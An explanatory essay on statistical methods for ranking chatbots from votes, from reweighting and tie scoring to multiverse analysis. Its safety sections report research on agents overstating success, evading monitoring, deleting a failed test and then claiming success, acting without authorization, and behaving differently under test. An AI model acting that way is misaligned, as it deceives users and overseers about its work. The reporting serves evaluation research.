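A gets 480 of the younger votes and 70 of the older ones, or 55% of the total. To match the census, the analyst counts each younger vote as half a vote (40% divided by 80%) and each older vote as three (60% divided by 20%). A's share becomes 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35% = 45%, so B wins. B wins in any target population where younger people make up less than 60%.

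The reweighted result is less precise because it relies heavily on 200 people. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, so the 1,000 votes give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones.

Post-stratification also assumes that the older people who voted resemble the older people who didn't. If most of the 200 older voters were retired programmers, the analyst would give each of them six times the weight of a younger voter and report the result as the view of over-45s in general. The method requires each voter's age, so it can't be used on anonymous votes.

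If both age groups had preferred the same model, that model would have won under any weights. The effect of weighting therefore depends on how much groups disagree.

### How far do groups disagree?

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured this disagreement in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, using a project called HUMAINE. All three work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies, so their employer benefits if recruited samples turn out to matter. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then chose the better model or declared a tie on each of five criteria: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and the overall winner.

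Arena removes anomalous voters after they have voted, but HUMAINE used an AI model to detect low-effort messages during the conversation and warn the participant. The study removed participants who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

The researchers recruited from 22 groups: three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations in the United States, and three age bands, four ethnic groups and five parties in Britain. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Collecting similar numbers from each group gives usable estimates for small groups but greatly overrepresents them in the total. The census weights correct for that.

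Every participant belongs to several strata at once. A 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat who prefers a certain model may do so for reasons connected with age, ethnicity, politics or none of them. Petrova and colleagues therefore fitted one regression to all the votes, in which A's advantage over B for a particular rater is:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Here θ is a model's general strength, and u is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The regression is hierarchical, meaning it estimates all the adjustments for a characteristic together and pulls them toward zero when the groups seem to differ little. This keeps a few odd votes in one group from producing a large adjustment. To get a score for the whole population, the researchers averaged the adjustments, weighted by census shares.

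Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank in one group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries.

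Chance alone would move some models, especially lower in the list, where many scores were too close to separate. But the strata were of similar size, so chance should have produced similar shifts for all three characteristics. The larger shift for age therefore probably reflects a real difference.

Age may affect the rankings through the topics people choose rather than through their taste. Participants chose their own topics, so if younger people asked about different things from older people, a model that is strong on those things would rank higher among the young. A company choosing a chatbot for its older customers can still use the age rankings as they are, since those customers will also bring their own topics. Finding out whether older people would judge the same answers differently would require showing both groups the same conversations.

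The regression also assumes that the three adjustments add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Conservative as on a Labour voter. Petrova and colleagues checked this indirectly, by comparing how often each combination of groups declared a tie. Combinations accounted for 7% of the variation in tie rates between age and political groups in the United States, but 50% between political and ethnic groups in Britain. The British figure is partly noise, because some combinations had very few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK. Adding terms for combinations would have fitted the data for these small groups more closely, but the estimates would have been based on a few dozen people.

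### Three ways to score a tie

Besides counting a tie as half a win or dropping it, an analyst can treat it as a third outcome, as HUMAINE does with the Davidson model. With η as A's advantage, the probabilities are:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

The tie parameter ν sets how readily people declare a tie. When two models are equally strong, η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν).

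HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in 10% of judgements on the overall winner and in 65% of judgements on "Trust, Ethics & Safety". Between equal models, those rates correspond to tie parameters of 0.22 and 3.71. Suppose A has the same advantage on both questions, an η of 0.3:

| Outcome | Overall winner (ν = 0.22) | Trust, Ethics & Safety (ν = 3.71) |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 58% | 23% |
| Tie | 10% | 64% |
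| B wins | 32% | 13% |
| A's share, ties as half | 63% | 55% |
| A's share, ties dropped | 65% | 65% |

Counting ties as half a win and dropping them give nearly the same result on the overall question. On the safety question, the same votes give A a win rate of about 55% if ties count as half and about 65% if the analyst drops them. On Arena's scale, those are leads of 37 and 104 points.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 55% is A's expected share of the points from a randomly chosen conversation, including the majority in which the rater saw no difference between the models. The 65% is A's share of wins in the minority of conversations where the rater did see a difference. An article that reported "A is preferred on safety 65% of the time" would mislead most readers about how often raters preferred A. HUMAINE's published score counts a tie as half a point,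 so equally large advantages produce smaller gaps between models in its safety scores than in its overall scores.

If every pair of models had the same tie parameter, the way ties are scored would change the gaps between models but not their order. The order can change when some models tie more than others. Suppose A and B each play 100 battles against a third model. A wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60, while B wins 65 and loses 35. If a tie counts as half a win, A scores 60% and B scores 65%. If ties are dropped, A rises to 75% and overtakes B, which stays at 65%. Dropping ties greatly helps a model that is rarely worse than its rivals but seldom noticeably better, which might well describe a cautious, reliable model.

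Raters also differ in how often they declare ties. On HUMAINE's overall question, people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie 9.7% of the time, and people aged 55 and over did so 12.5% of the time. On task performance, the rates were 32% and 39%. HUMAINE fits one tie parameter per question for all raters, so it treats these age groups as equally willing to declare a tie.

Arena now combines votes from ordinary battles, about a quarter of which are ties, with votes from converted one-model chats, which include no ties. Suppose that in the converted chats, everyone who would have called a tie skips the vote, and everyone else votes. A model that scores 55% in ordinary battles, with a quarter of them tied, would then score about 57% in the converted chats. Its lead would be 47 rating points instead of 35, even though it performed no better there.

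### Why were most safety judgements ties?

Petrova and colleagues suggest that the 65% tie rate could mean the models have become equally safe. They lean toward their other explanation, that ordinary conversations may not give people the chance to see how safe a model is.

HUMAINE's conversations probably gave the chatbots few chances to differ in safety. An AI model classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information, and the most common subjects after health were sports, technology and cooking. Two chatbots discussing a football match are unlikely to differ in safety, even if one of them would help a user write a phishing email.

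Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse for a test it published in December 2026, according to ifeng's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about one request for every 245 conversations, though Arena may have left some out. The requests concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models worked as agents with tools in an environment cut off from the internet, and another AI system graded whether they had helped.

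On average, the models complied with the request in about 15% of runs. The rate ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Models whose compliance rates differ twelvefold are not equally safe. HUMAINE compared other models, but the result shows that current models can differ this much without the difference ever coming up in a chat about football.

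Even a user who made such a request might misjudge the answer. In 29.5% of cases, according to ifeng, the model took some action before refusing, so someone who read only the closing message would have seen just the refusal.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) also found that models behave differently from one another, among closed models as well as open ones. It tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios designed to put them under pressure, covering 37 behaviors in areas such as honesty, manipulation and accepting human correction. The researchers used an AI judge, which they checked against human judges. A statistical analysis found a general factor, meaning that models that behaved well in one respect tended to behave well in others. Such a factor could not appear if the models all behaved alike.

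Third, participants may not have known how to interpret the question. "Trust, Ethics & Safety" covers reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, and a rater might think one model more reliable and the other more ethical. HUMAINE also has a single tie button, so a tie may mean that both models were trustworthy, that neither was, or that the rater could not tell. In a pilot study with 514 people, ratings of trust and safety correlated with ratings of general performance, so even some decisive safety votes may reflect which model the rater liked better overall.

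The tie rate is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are equally safe, but fairly good evidence that voting after an ordinary chat is a poor way to compare their safety.

### Counting failures instead of votes

If conversations seldom reveal safety differences and users may overlook them, an analyst can examine models' behavior instead of people's preferences. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions, in which a model uses tools to carry out a user's task.

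The index tracks signs of failure. According to Arena's changelog, these include unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Deleting a user's files without permission is an unauthorized action, and falsely claiming to have run a check is a deceptive completion. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even the best models sometimes failed in these ways.

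The sessions come from Arena's agent platform, where people write software, research purchases and produce documents. In one week, three quarters of the platform's sessions used at least one tool. The platform assigns a model to each session at random, according to Arena's methodology for ranking agents. This should give every model a similar mix of easy and risky jobs, so that a model doesn't look safe merely because careful people choose it.

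Outside evidence suggests that the failures are common enough to measure but too rare for an individual voter to notice. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organization, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. About 2% of sessions included severe cases of overstating success, and about 2% included severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

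At a rate of 2%, a user would meet one such case in 50 sessions and might believe the report. The Alignment Index has about 3,300 sessions per model if they are evenly spread, which is enough to estimate a 2% failure rate to within about half a percentage point and distinguish it from 3%.

The index has limits of its own:

- It covers what agents do in the work that Arena's users bring, and those users are still volunteers. A model that never deletes a file without permission might still give dangerous medical advice.
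- With 90,000 sessions, AI models almost certainly have to do most of the judging. Arena itself reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Deciding whether a user authorized an action is a different task from choosing an answer, but a judge could be lenient toward its own kind there too.
- An index adds several kinds of failure together, so someone has to decide how many false claims are as bad as one deleted folder.

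Definitions matter as much for agent measures as they do for votes. Agent Arena, Arena's broader leaderboard for agents, measures how well models respond to correction. Until 30 September 2026, according to Arena, the score covered only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made few mistakes had few chances to earn credit. Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge. Two weeks later it redefined another measure, for command-line errors, and many models moved.

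Petrova and colleagues had called for tests built around specific situations, such as requests for high-stakes advice, and their company, Prolific, now has one. Its *Leaderboards* presents HUMAINE next to a separate ranking for alignment, and its *Alignment Leaderboard* describes automated tests of whether a model admits uncertainty, refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it. Scripted tests can put every model in the same dangerous situation, which Arena's users rarely do. But a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and the people who write the scenarios decide what counts as good behavior.

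### A ranking for each person

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models for individual users instead of coarse groups such as age bands or parties. They took an early public release of Chatbot Arena votes from 13,383 people, kept the 115 who had voted in at least 25 battles, and calculated a separate ranking for each. The data covered 20 models, and the 115 users had written an average of 59 different prompts each.

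Gârbacea and colleagues then compared each personal ranking with the ranking based on everyone's votes, counting only models that the person had seen. When models were ranked by Bradley–Terry strength, the average rank correlation was 0.04, and 57% of the users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking fails to capture most users' preferences and that people need their own rankings.

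The argument is sensible, but the 0.04 is poor evidence for it. When the researchers used Elo ratings instead of Bradley–Terry, the average correlation was 0.43. Both figures come from the same people and the same votes, so the difference must come from how the ratings are calculated. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. It is certainly more sensitive to small samples. If a model has played one battle and won it, the Bradley–Terry strength that makes this result most probable is infinite. With the researchers' settings, Elo would raise the model by 16 points after a win over an equal opponent and leave it in the middle of the list.

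Even the correlation of 0.43 might arise if all users had the same taste. Suppose they do, and the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A user with 60 votes spread over 20 models has seen each model about six times, so chance moves each win rate by about 20 points. The correlation between that user's win rates and the true ones would be about 15/√(15² + 20²), or 0.6. For a user with 25 votes, it would be 0.43.

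People surely differ in what they want from a chatbot, but a few dozen votes cannot show by how much. Testing each personal ranking on votes that were not used to build it would give a better idea. Gârbacea and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict each user's ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. With 778 measurements per user and 115 users, such a network can easily learn chance patterns in the sample.

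### Choosing a set of models instead of an average

Another response to disagreement is to stop ranking models in a single order. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, do this with a method from voting theory. They argue that a model can beat every other model head to head and still not come first in a Bradley–Terry ranking, and that adding a near-copy of one model can reorder the others. The second problem matters on a leaderboard where companies enter several versions of the same model.

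The method starts from the margin between each pair of models:

M_ij = (wins of i over j − wins of j over i) / (battles that either of them won)

A lottery gives each model a probability. Someone using the lottery draws a model at random with those probabilities, and an opponent then picks the model, or mixture of models, most likely to beat it. The maximal lottery is the one that does best against this worst opponent:

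choose p to maximize min over q of Σ p_i q_j M_ij

One method assigns each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random with those probabilities wins, on average, at least half of the decisive votes against any model. If one model beats all others, it gets the whole probability. If three models beat one another in a circle by equal margins, each gets a third. Adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability between the two.

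Khalaf and colleagues also show a weakness, with an invented example of three models and two languages:

| Battle | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against Model 2 | Model 1 wins 80% | Model 1 wins 80% |
| Model 2 against Model 3 | Model 2 wins 80% | Model 2 wins 80% |
| Model 1 against Model 3 | Model 1 wins 80% | Model 3 wins 80% |

If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, Model 1 beats both other models and the lottery gives it a probability of 100%. If they cast 49%, Model 3 narrowly beats Model 1 in the pooled votes, and Model 1's probability falls to 49.5%, with 1% for Model 2 and 49.5% for Model 3.

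Their remedy, the robust lottery, maximizes the worst result in any group, not just in the pooled votes. In the example, it picks Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third of the time. This mix wins at least 40% of the time in either language against any opponent, while always using Model 1 would win only 20% of the time among Spanish speakers against Model 3.

On real Arena votes grouped by prompt language, the ordinary maximal lottery assigned all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

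The results of a lottery also depend on the analyst's other choices. Khalaf and colleagues count only decisive votes, so three wins, one loss and 96 ties produce the same margin as 75 wins and 25 losses. Two chatbots that were never compared get a margin of zero, as if they were equal, while Bradley–Terry would estimate the gap from their common opponents. The analyst must also choose the groups. A robust lottery protects Spanish speakers only if they are treated as a separate group, and a small group with noisy votes can determine the whole result.

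### Whose preferences should a ranking describe?

Most people who argue about how to weight votes have a commercial interest or a particular user in mind. Having different users in mind explains more of their disagreement than commercial interests do.

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, argues for using experts because casual voters on Arena do not check facts, so a confident invention with bold headers can beat a correct answer. This argument is strong for questions with a right answer, because a vote from someone who cannot spot the error gives no information about accuracy. But layout may sway experts too, since MedArena's clinicians also tended to favor formatted answers. Experts are also poor judges of whether a layperson would understand the advice.

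Petrova and colleagues want representative samples because developers train on preference data. They warn that if the feedback comes mainly from young, technically minded people, each round of training will make chatbots suit those people better and everyone else a little worse. Representative weights are appropriate for decisions that affect the whole public, such as how a widely used chatbot should behave by default.

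Gârbacea and colleagues favor personal rankings because neither the experts' average nor the public's is the right quantity to estimate for someone picking a chatbot for their own work. Collecting enough votes from one person is difficult, but pooling votes from people who ask similar questions would be a workable compromise.

Representative weighting has a drawback for safety because it dilutes the effect of harm to small groups on the overall score. Suppose a model gives bad advice to people with a rare illness, who make up 5% of the population, and its share of their votes drops from 50% to zero. If everyone else votes as before, the model's overall share falls from 50% to 47.5%, or about 17 Arena points. An adjustment for bold text could hide a change of that size. A robust lottery would respond much more strongly, but only if the analyst had asked voters about the illness.

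## How can all the reasonable analyses be run and compared?

Most studies of chatbot votes change one analytic choice at a time, which can miss choices that matter only in combination. For example, dropping ties might leave the raw ranking unchanged but reorder a length-adjusted one. Multiverse analysis can detect such effects because it runs every reasonable combination of choices.

### Building a multiverse

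Psychologists gave the method its name in 2016, though several fields had already developed similar methods under other names. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps:

1. List the decisions that an analyst could have made differently.
2. Find legitimate alternatives for each one.
3. Combine the alternatives, leaving out combinations that make no sense.
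4. Run the analysis for every combination that remains.

The number of possible analyses grows quickly with each added choice. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with three ways to measure something, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them. That makes 36 analyses, and if a researcher publishes only one, readers don't know what results the other 35 would have given.

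The third step is easy to skip, but Short and colleagues warn that two options can each be reasonable and still make a poor pair. For example, a strict rule for discarding extreme values and a complicated model may each be fine in general, but in a small sample the rule may leave too little data to fit the model.

Linde and colleagues tried the method on a published finding, based on 61 outlets in 11 countries, that news outlets write more about China when their country trades more with it. They varied six decisions, including which words count as a mention of China, how many mentions an article needs and which statistical model to fit. The estimate was positive in all 144 resulting combinations, but the evidence was weaker in some, where the uncertainty interval included zero.

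They also recommend reporting the combinations for which the software fails to produce an answer. This can happen with chatbot votes, for instance when a filter leaves a model with only a handful of battles, all of them wins, which makes its estimated strength infinite. An analyst who drops that combination without reporting it hides the fact that the filter removed too many votes.

### Drawing and testing a specification curve

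Hundreds of results are hard to read in a table. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed plotting all the estimates from smallest to largest and marking the choices behind each one underneath. Readers can then see the range of results and which choices lead to low or high estimates.

Their main example was a claim that Kiju Jung and three co-authors published in 2014. It held that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. Four critical letters followed, proposing other ways to analyze the data. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions:

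- which storms to leave out (the original analysis omitted the two deadliest)
- how to measure the femininity of a name
- what else to adjust for
- which type of regression to use
- whether to look for an effect in all storms or a larger effect in destructive ones

These led to 1,728 specifications, with estimates ranging from one death fewer to 12 deaths more for a feminine name. Of the estimates, 1,704 were positive, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. Simonsohn and colleagues say that a single curve in the original paper would have been better than publishing critical letters and replies about individual specifications.

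A reader might still be impressed that nearly 99% of the estimates point the same way. But all the specifications use nearly the same storms. If a few deadly storms happened to have feminine names, that accident would push almost every estimate up together. A joint permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce such a curve:

1. Shuffle the names among the storms at random. This breaks any link between names and deaths and leaves the rest of the data as it was.
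2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data.
3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Summarize each curve in one number, and count how many shuffled curves have a number at least as extreme as the real one.

The p-value is the share of shuffled curves that qualify. A small p-value means chance would rarely produce such a result. Simonsohn and colleagues used three summary numbers. They applied the same test to a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious resumes with randomly assigned names.

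| Finding | Median effect | Estimates in the predicted direction | Significant estimates in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer calls | 3.1 percentage points (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
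| A better resume helps those applicants less | 2.0 percentage points (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

The real hurricane data produced 37 significant results, and 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets produced at least as many, so the real data had no more than chance usually gives. The finding about calls is strong, but the evidence that better resumes help Black applicants less is mixed.

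Agreement in direction is weak evidence, even when unanimous. All 90 estimates for calls had the same sign, yet the p-value was 0.125. The test counts a shuffled dataset that exactly matches the real result as half, so in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets, all 90 estimates must also have had the same sign. For the same reason, a chatbot's lead in 240 of 252 specifications does not count as passing 240 separate tests.

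The joint test, which relies on resampling, also protects against false alarms from a badly chosen model. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, simulated data that had no real effect and violated the assumptions of the five regressions they ran on it. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. The joint tests kept the rate at 5% or slightly above. However, resampling doesn't show whether the model addresses the right question.

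An analyst could apply the test to votes by shuffling the names of two models among the battles they fought in the same week. If the models were interchangeable, this would make no systematic difference, because Arena assigns models to battles at random. Shuffling within a single week matters because Arena shows new models more often than old ones.

Shuffling the two models' names suits only the raw ranking, because it also mixes up their styles and so tests whether the models are alike in style and content together. For an adjusted ranking, the analyst could simulate votes from a regression that gives the two models equal strength but leaves the length and formatting of their answers unchanged. Running every specification on many of these simulated datasets would show how large a gap can arise by chance between models that are equal apart from style.

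### Which analyses belong on one curve?

A curve is informative only if the analyses on it are different routes to the same quantity. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that researchers seldom check this. Two analyses may differ because one uses a better measurement, because they estimate different effects, or because one is much more precise. The researchers sort decisions into three types, which apply to chatbot votes as follows:

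| Type of decision | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type E: the options are equivalent | Put them on one curve | Two sensible formulas for the gap in length |
| Type N: the options are not equivalent | Drop the worse one, or analyze it separately | Counting list items with a rule that also counts bold phrases |
| Type U: nobody knows | Explore each option separately | Treating length as a confounder or as a mediator |

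Treating every decision as Type E can hide a correct result among many worse analyses. Five decisions with two options each give 32 analyses. If one option is better in each decision, only one of the 32 analyses (3%) makes the better choice every time. With three options per decision, the share falls to one in 243 (0.4%).

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which they set the true effect of inflammation on depression to 0.20. They then ran a mechanical multiverse, using every combination of 19 ways to measure inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for extreme values. The median of the 1,216 estimates was 0.01, which would suggest almost no effect, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant.

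When they instead justified each choice, only 12 analyses were left. These formed two sets of six, because the role of fatigue could not be determined from the data. Fatigue might be a step between inflammation and depression, or it might be a result of both, in which case adjusting for it creates a bias. The six estimates that did not adjust for fatigue, which matched how the researchers had generated the data, ranged from 0.14 to 0.16, and all were significant. They were somewhat below the true value because blood markers measure inflammation imperfectly. The six that adjusted for fatigue ranged from −0.04 to 0.01.

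A serious objection to multiverse analysis is that people can choose which analyses to include to get the result they want. They can add poor analyses until a finding looks fragile, or defend the finding by adding near-copies of the analysis that worked. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude such copies by rule. For example, they would not count both log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1).

But researchers who are allowed to leave out analyses they consider poor can also leave out inconvenient ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers have to publish their reasons for each decision, so that readers can check them. Simonsohn and colleagues add that it is harder to slant a whole family of analyses unnoticed than to slant one. Linde and colleagues accept that researchers are also free to choose which decisions to vary, and advise them to register the list in advance.

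These replies are convincing as long as the researcher publishes every result along with the choices behind it. A reader who thinks a third of the specifications are poor can then ignore them. If the researcher reports only a pooled summary, such as "the effect appeared in 30% of analyses", the reader cannot remove the poor specifications from that figure.

Raw and adjusted rankings estimate different quantities, so they need separate curves. Del Giudice and Gangestad made two sets for the same reason. A model can lead in one ranking and trail in the other without contradiction, and the average of the two estimates neither quantity.

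Simonsohn and colleagues plotted results from different sets of control variables on one curve in their hurricane analysis. They expected the controls to matter little because storms are named more or less at random. Chatbot platforms also assign models at random, and an analyst can adjust for something fixed before the assignment, such as the difficulty of the prompt, without changing the comparison. But a style feature such as the length of an answer is determined after the assignment and depends partly on the model, so adjusting for it changes what is being compared.

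### Eight rankings from August 2024

The tables that LMSYS published when it introduced style adjustment contain a small multiverse. They rank models under four style settings (no adjustment, length alone, formatting alone, and both), first for all prompts and then for hard prompts only. The models are history now, but the tables are still useful as an example because they show eight specifications side by side. Five of the models ranked as follows:

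| Prompts | Adjusted for | ChatGPT-4o-latest | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Grok-2-mini | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| All | Length | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| All | Formatting | 1 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 8 |
| All | Both | 1 | 4 | 11 | 18 | 10 |
| Hard | Nothing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Hard | Length | 1 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Hard | Formatting | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
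| Hard | Both | 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 7 |

Some models are tied in these ranks, such as the five that share sixth place in the first row, and a one-place difference may be noise.

Some conclusions hold for every style setting and prompt set. ChatGPT-4o-latest is first in all eight specifications, though it shares first place in two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above GPT-4o-mini in seven and ties with it in the other.

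The comparison between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus looks hopeless by contrast. GPT-4o-mini ranks higher in three specifications, ties in two and ranks lower in three. Sorting the eight by the size of its lead, as in a specification curve, reveals a pattern:

| GPT-4o-mini's lead over Claude 3 Opus | Adjusted for | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 places | Nothing | All |
| 10 places | Nothing | Hard |
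| 6 places | Length | All |
| 0 places | Length | Hard |
| 0 places | Formatting | Hard |
| −1 place | Both | All |
| −3 places | Formatting | All |
| −4 places | Both | Hard |

GPT-4o-mini is ten places ahead in both raw rankings and behind in both rankings with the full adjustment, so the median lead of zero doesn't mean the two models are evenly matched. Switching between all prompts and hard prompts can turn a lead into a tie but never reverses the order.

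An analyst can find the decisive choice by comparing specifications that differ in only one respect. Applying the full style adjustment reduces GPT-4o-mini's lead over Claude 3 Opus by 11 places on all prompts and 14 on hard ones. Switching between all prompts and hard ones changes the lead by 0, 6, 3 and 3 places under the four style settings. Style adjustment is clearly the decisive choice here, so the eight rankings give fairly consistent answers to two questions. People preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers as written, and the regression predicts that they would have preferred Claude 3 Opus's at equal length and formatting, although on all prompts the predicted difference is only one place.

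The split is even clearer for Grok-2-mini and Claude 3 Opus. Grok-2-mini ranks above Claude 3 Opus in both raw rankings and below it in all six adjusted ones. In a pooled summary, Grok-2-mini would win in a quarter of the specifications, but only because LMSYS published three adjusted settings and one raw one. The fraction would change if LMSYS had published another setting.

The example has other limits. The eight rankings share many votes because hard prompts are a subset of all prompts. They also use the same rule for ties, the same way of weighting raters and the same formula for measuring the gap in style.

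### A full grid for chatbot votes

Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of chatbot votes. Researchers have varied the style features, the filters or the tie rule, but not all of them together. A reasonable first grid would have five choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Style adjustment | None, or one of three feature sets (length, formatting, both) with one of two formulas for the gap | 7 |
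| Prompts | All, hard, expert | 3 |
| Ties | Half a win, dropped, a third outcome | 3 |
| Raters | Every vote equal, or post-stratified | 2 |
| Cleaning | Standard filters, or standard filters plus removal of voters with anomalous patterns | 2 |

That makes 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 252 specifications. The two formulas for the gap are the difference divided by the sum, which LMSYS uses, and the tanh curve from AlpacaEval. If the data lack rater demographics such as age but show which votes came from the same person, the analyst could weight each person equally instead of post-stratifying.

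The 252 specifications should be split across at least four curves, one for the raw ranking with 36 specifications and one for each of the three feature sets with 72. The grid has six ways of adjusting for style and only one way of not adjusting, so 216 specifications adjust and 36 don't. On a single curve, a model that led in every raw specification and trailed in every adjusted one would come out ahead in just 14% of the total.

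Strictly, the grid addresses more than four questions. Choosing expert prompts changes which requests the result describes, and post-stratifying changes whose preferences it describes. A win rate also has a different meaning when ties count as half a win than under the other two tie rules. Four style questions, three sets of prompts, two populations and two meanings of a win make 48 different questions, each with between two and eight specifications.

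Specifications that address the same question are closer to equivalent. Both formulas for the gap give zero when two answers are equally long, so they differ only in how the advantage grows with the gap. Both cleaning rules are meant to keep honest votes. If results differ sharply within one of these groups, the finding is fragile. A difference between groups may only mean that the questions have different answers.

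An analyst therefore has to decide which question matters before looking at the results. The procedure could go like this:

1. State the claim as a number. "Model A is better" is too vague. "Model A leads Model B by at least 10 points on hard prompts, with styles as they are, every vote equal and a tie worth half a win" picks out one of the 48 questions.
2. Write down every option in the grid, with the reason for including it and whether it changes the question. Publish this list before running anything. Votes on a platform like Arena keep arriving, so the analyst can settle the list using one month's votes and test the claim on the next month's.
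3. Fit all the specifications, including those outside the main question, and record any that fail.
4. Draw the curves. Below each one, mark the prompts, tie rule, rater weights and cleaning rule behind every estimate.
5. Look for the decisive choice by comparing specifications that match in everything else. The grid contains 126 such pairs for the cleaning rule and 108 for the formula.
6. Run the joint test separately for each question the analyst wants to draw a conclusion about.

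The joint test is the slowest part. With 500 resampled datasets, the whole grid requires 126,000 regressions, which would take a single processor 35 hours at one second each. For larger grids, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset of the specifications.

Some combinations of choices in the grid will have too few votes. A model with 5,000 votes has only about 275 on expert prompts, and if post-stratification halved the effective sample, those would be only as precise as about 138 equally weighted votes. Short and colleagues warn about this kind of pair, in which each option is reasonable but the combination is not. The analyst should set a minimum number of votes in advance and list the specifications that fall below it.

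The final report should give the results separately for each question. Here is an invented example: "Model A led by 12 to 31 points in all 36 raw specifications. After adjustment for length, it led in the 48 specifications that used all prompts or hard prompts, and trailed in the 24 that used expert prompts." Readers can learn from this, but not from "Model A led in most specifications", that length does not explain A's lead on ordinary requests and that anyone with expert questions should look more closely.

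Each estimate also needs its own confidence interval, because a model could lead by three points in every specification just by chance.

### What happens when AI runs the analyses?

Running a grid of 252 specifications would once have taken a lot of work. AI agents can now write and run such analyses with little human effort, which makes multiverse analysis practical but also makes it easy to search for a convenient result.

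Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents real datasets on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received the opposing belief, and all had instructions to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

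The agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same data. The gap between the agents was still 0.008 after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

In the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents picked an analysis to report. Given much the same negative estimate, an agent with the anti-immigration belief accepted it as a finding, while one with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and added more controls, and a careful statistician could have done either.

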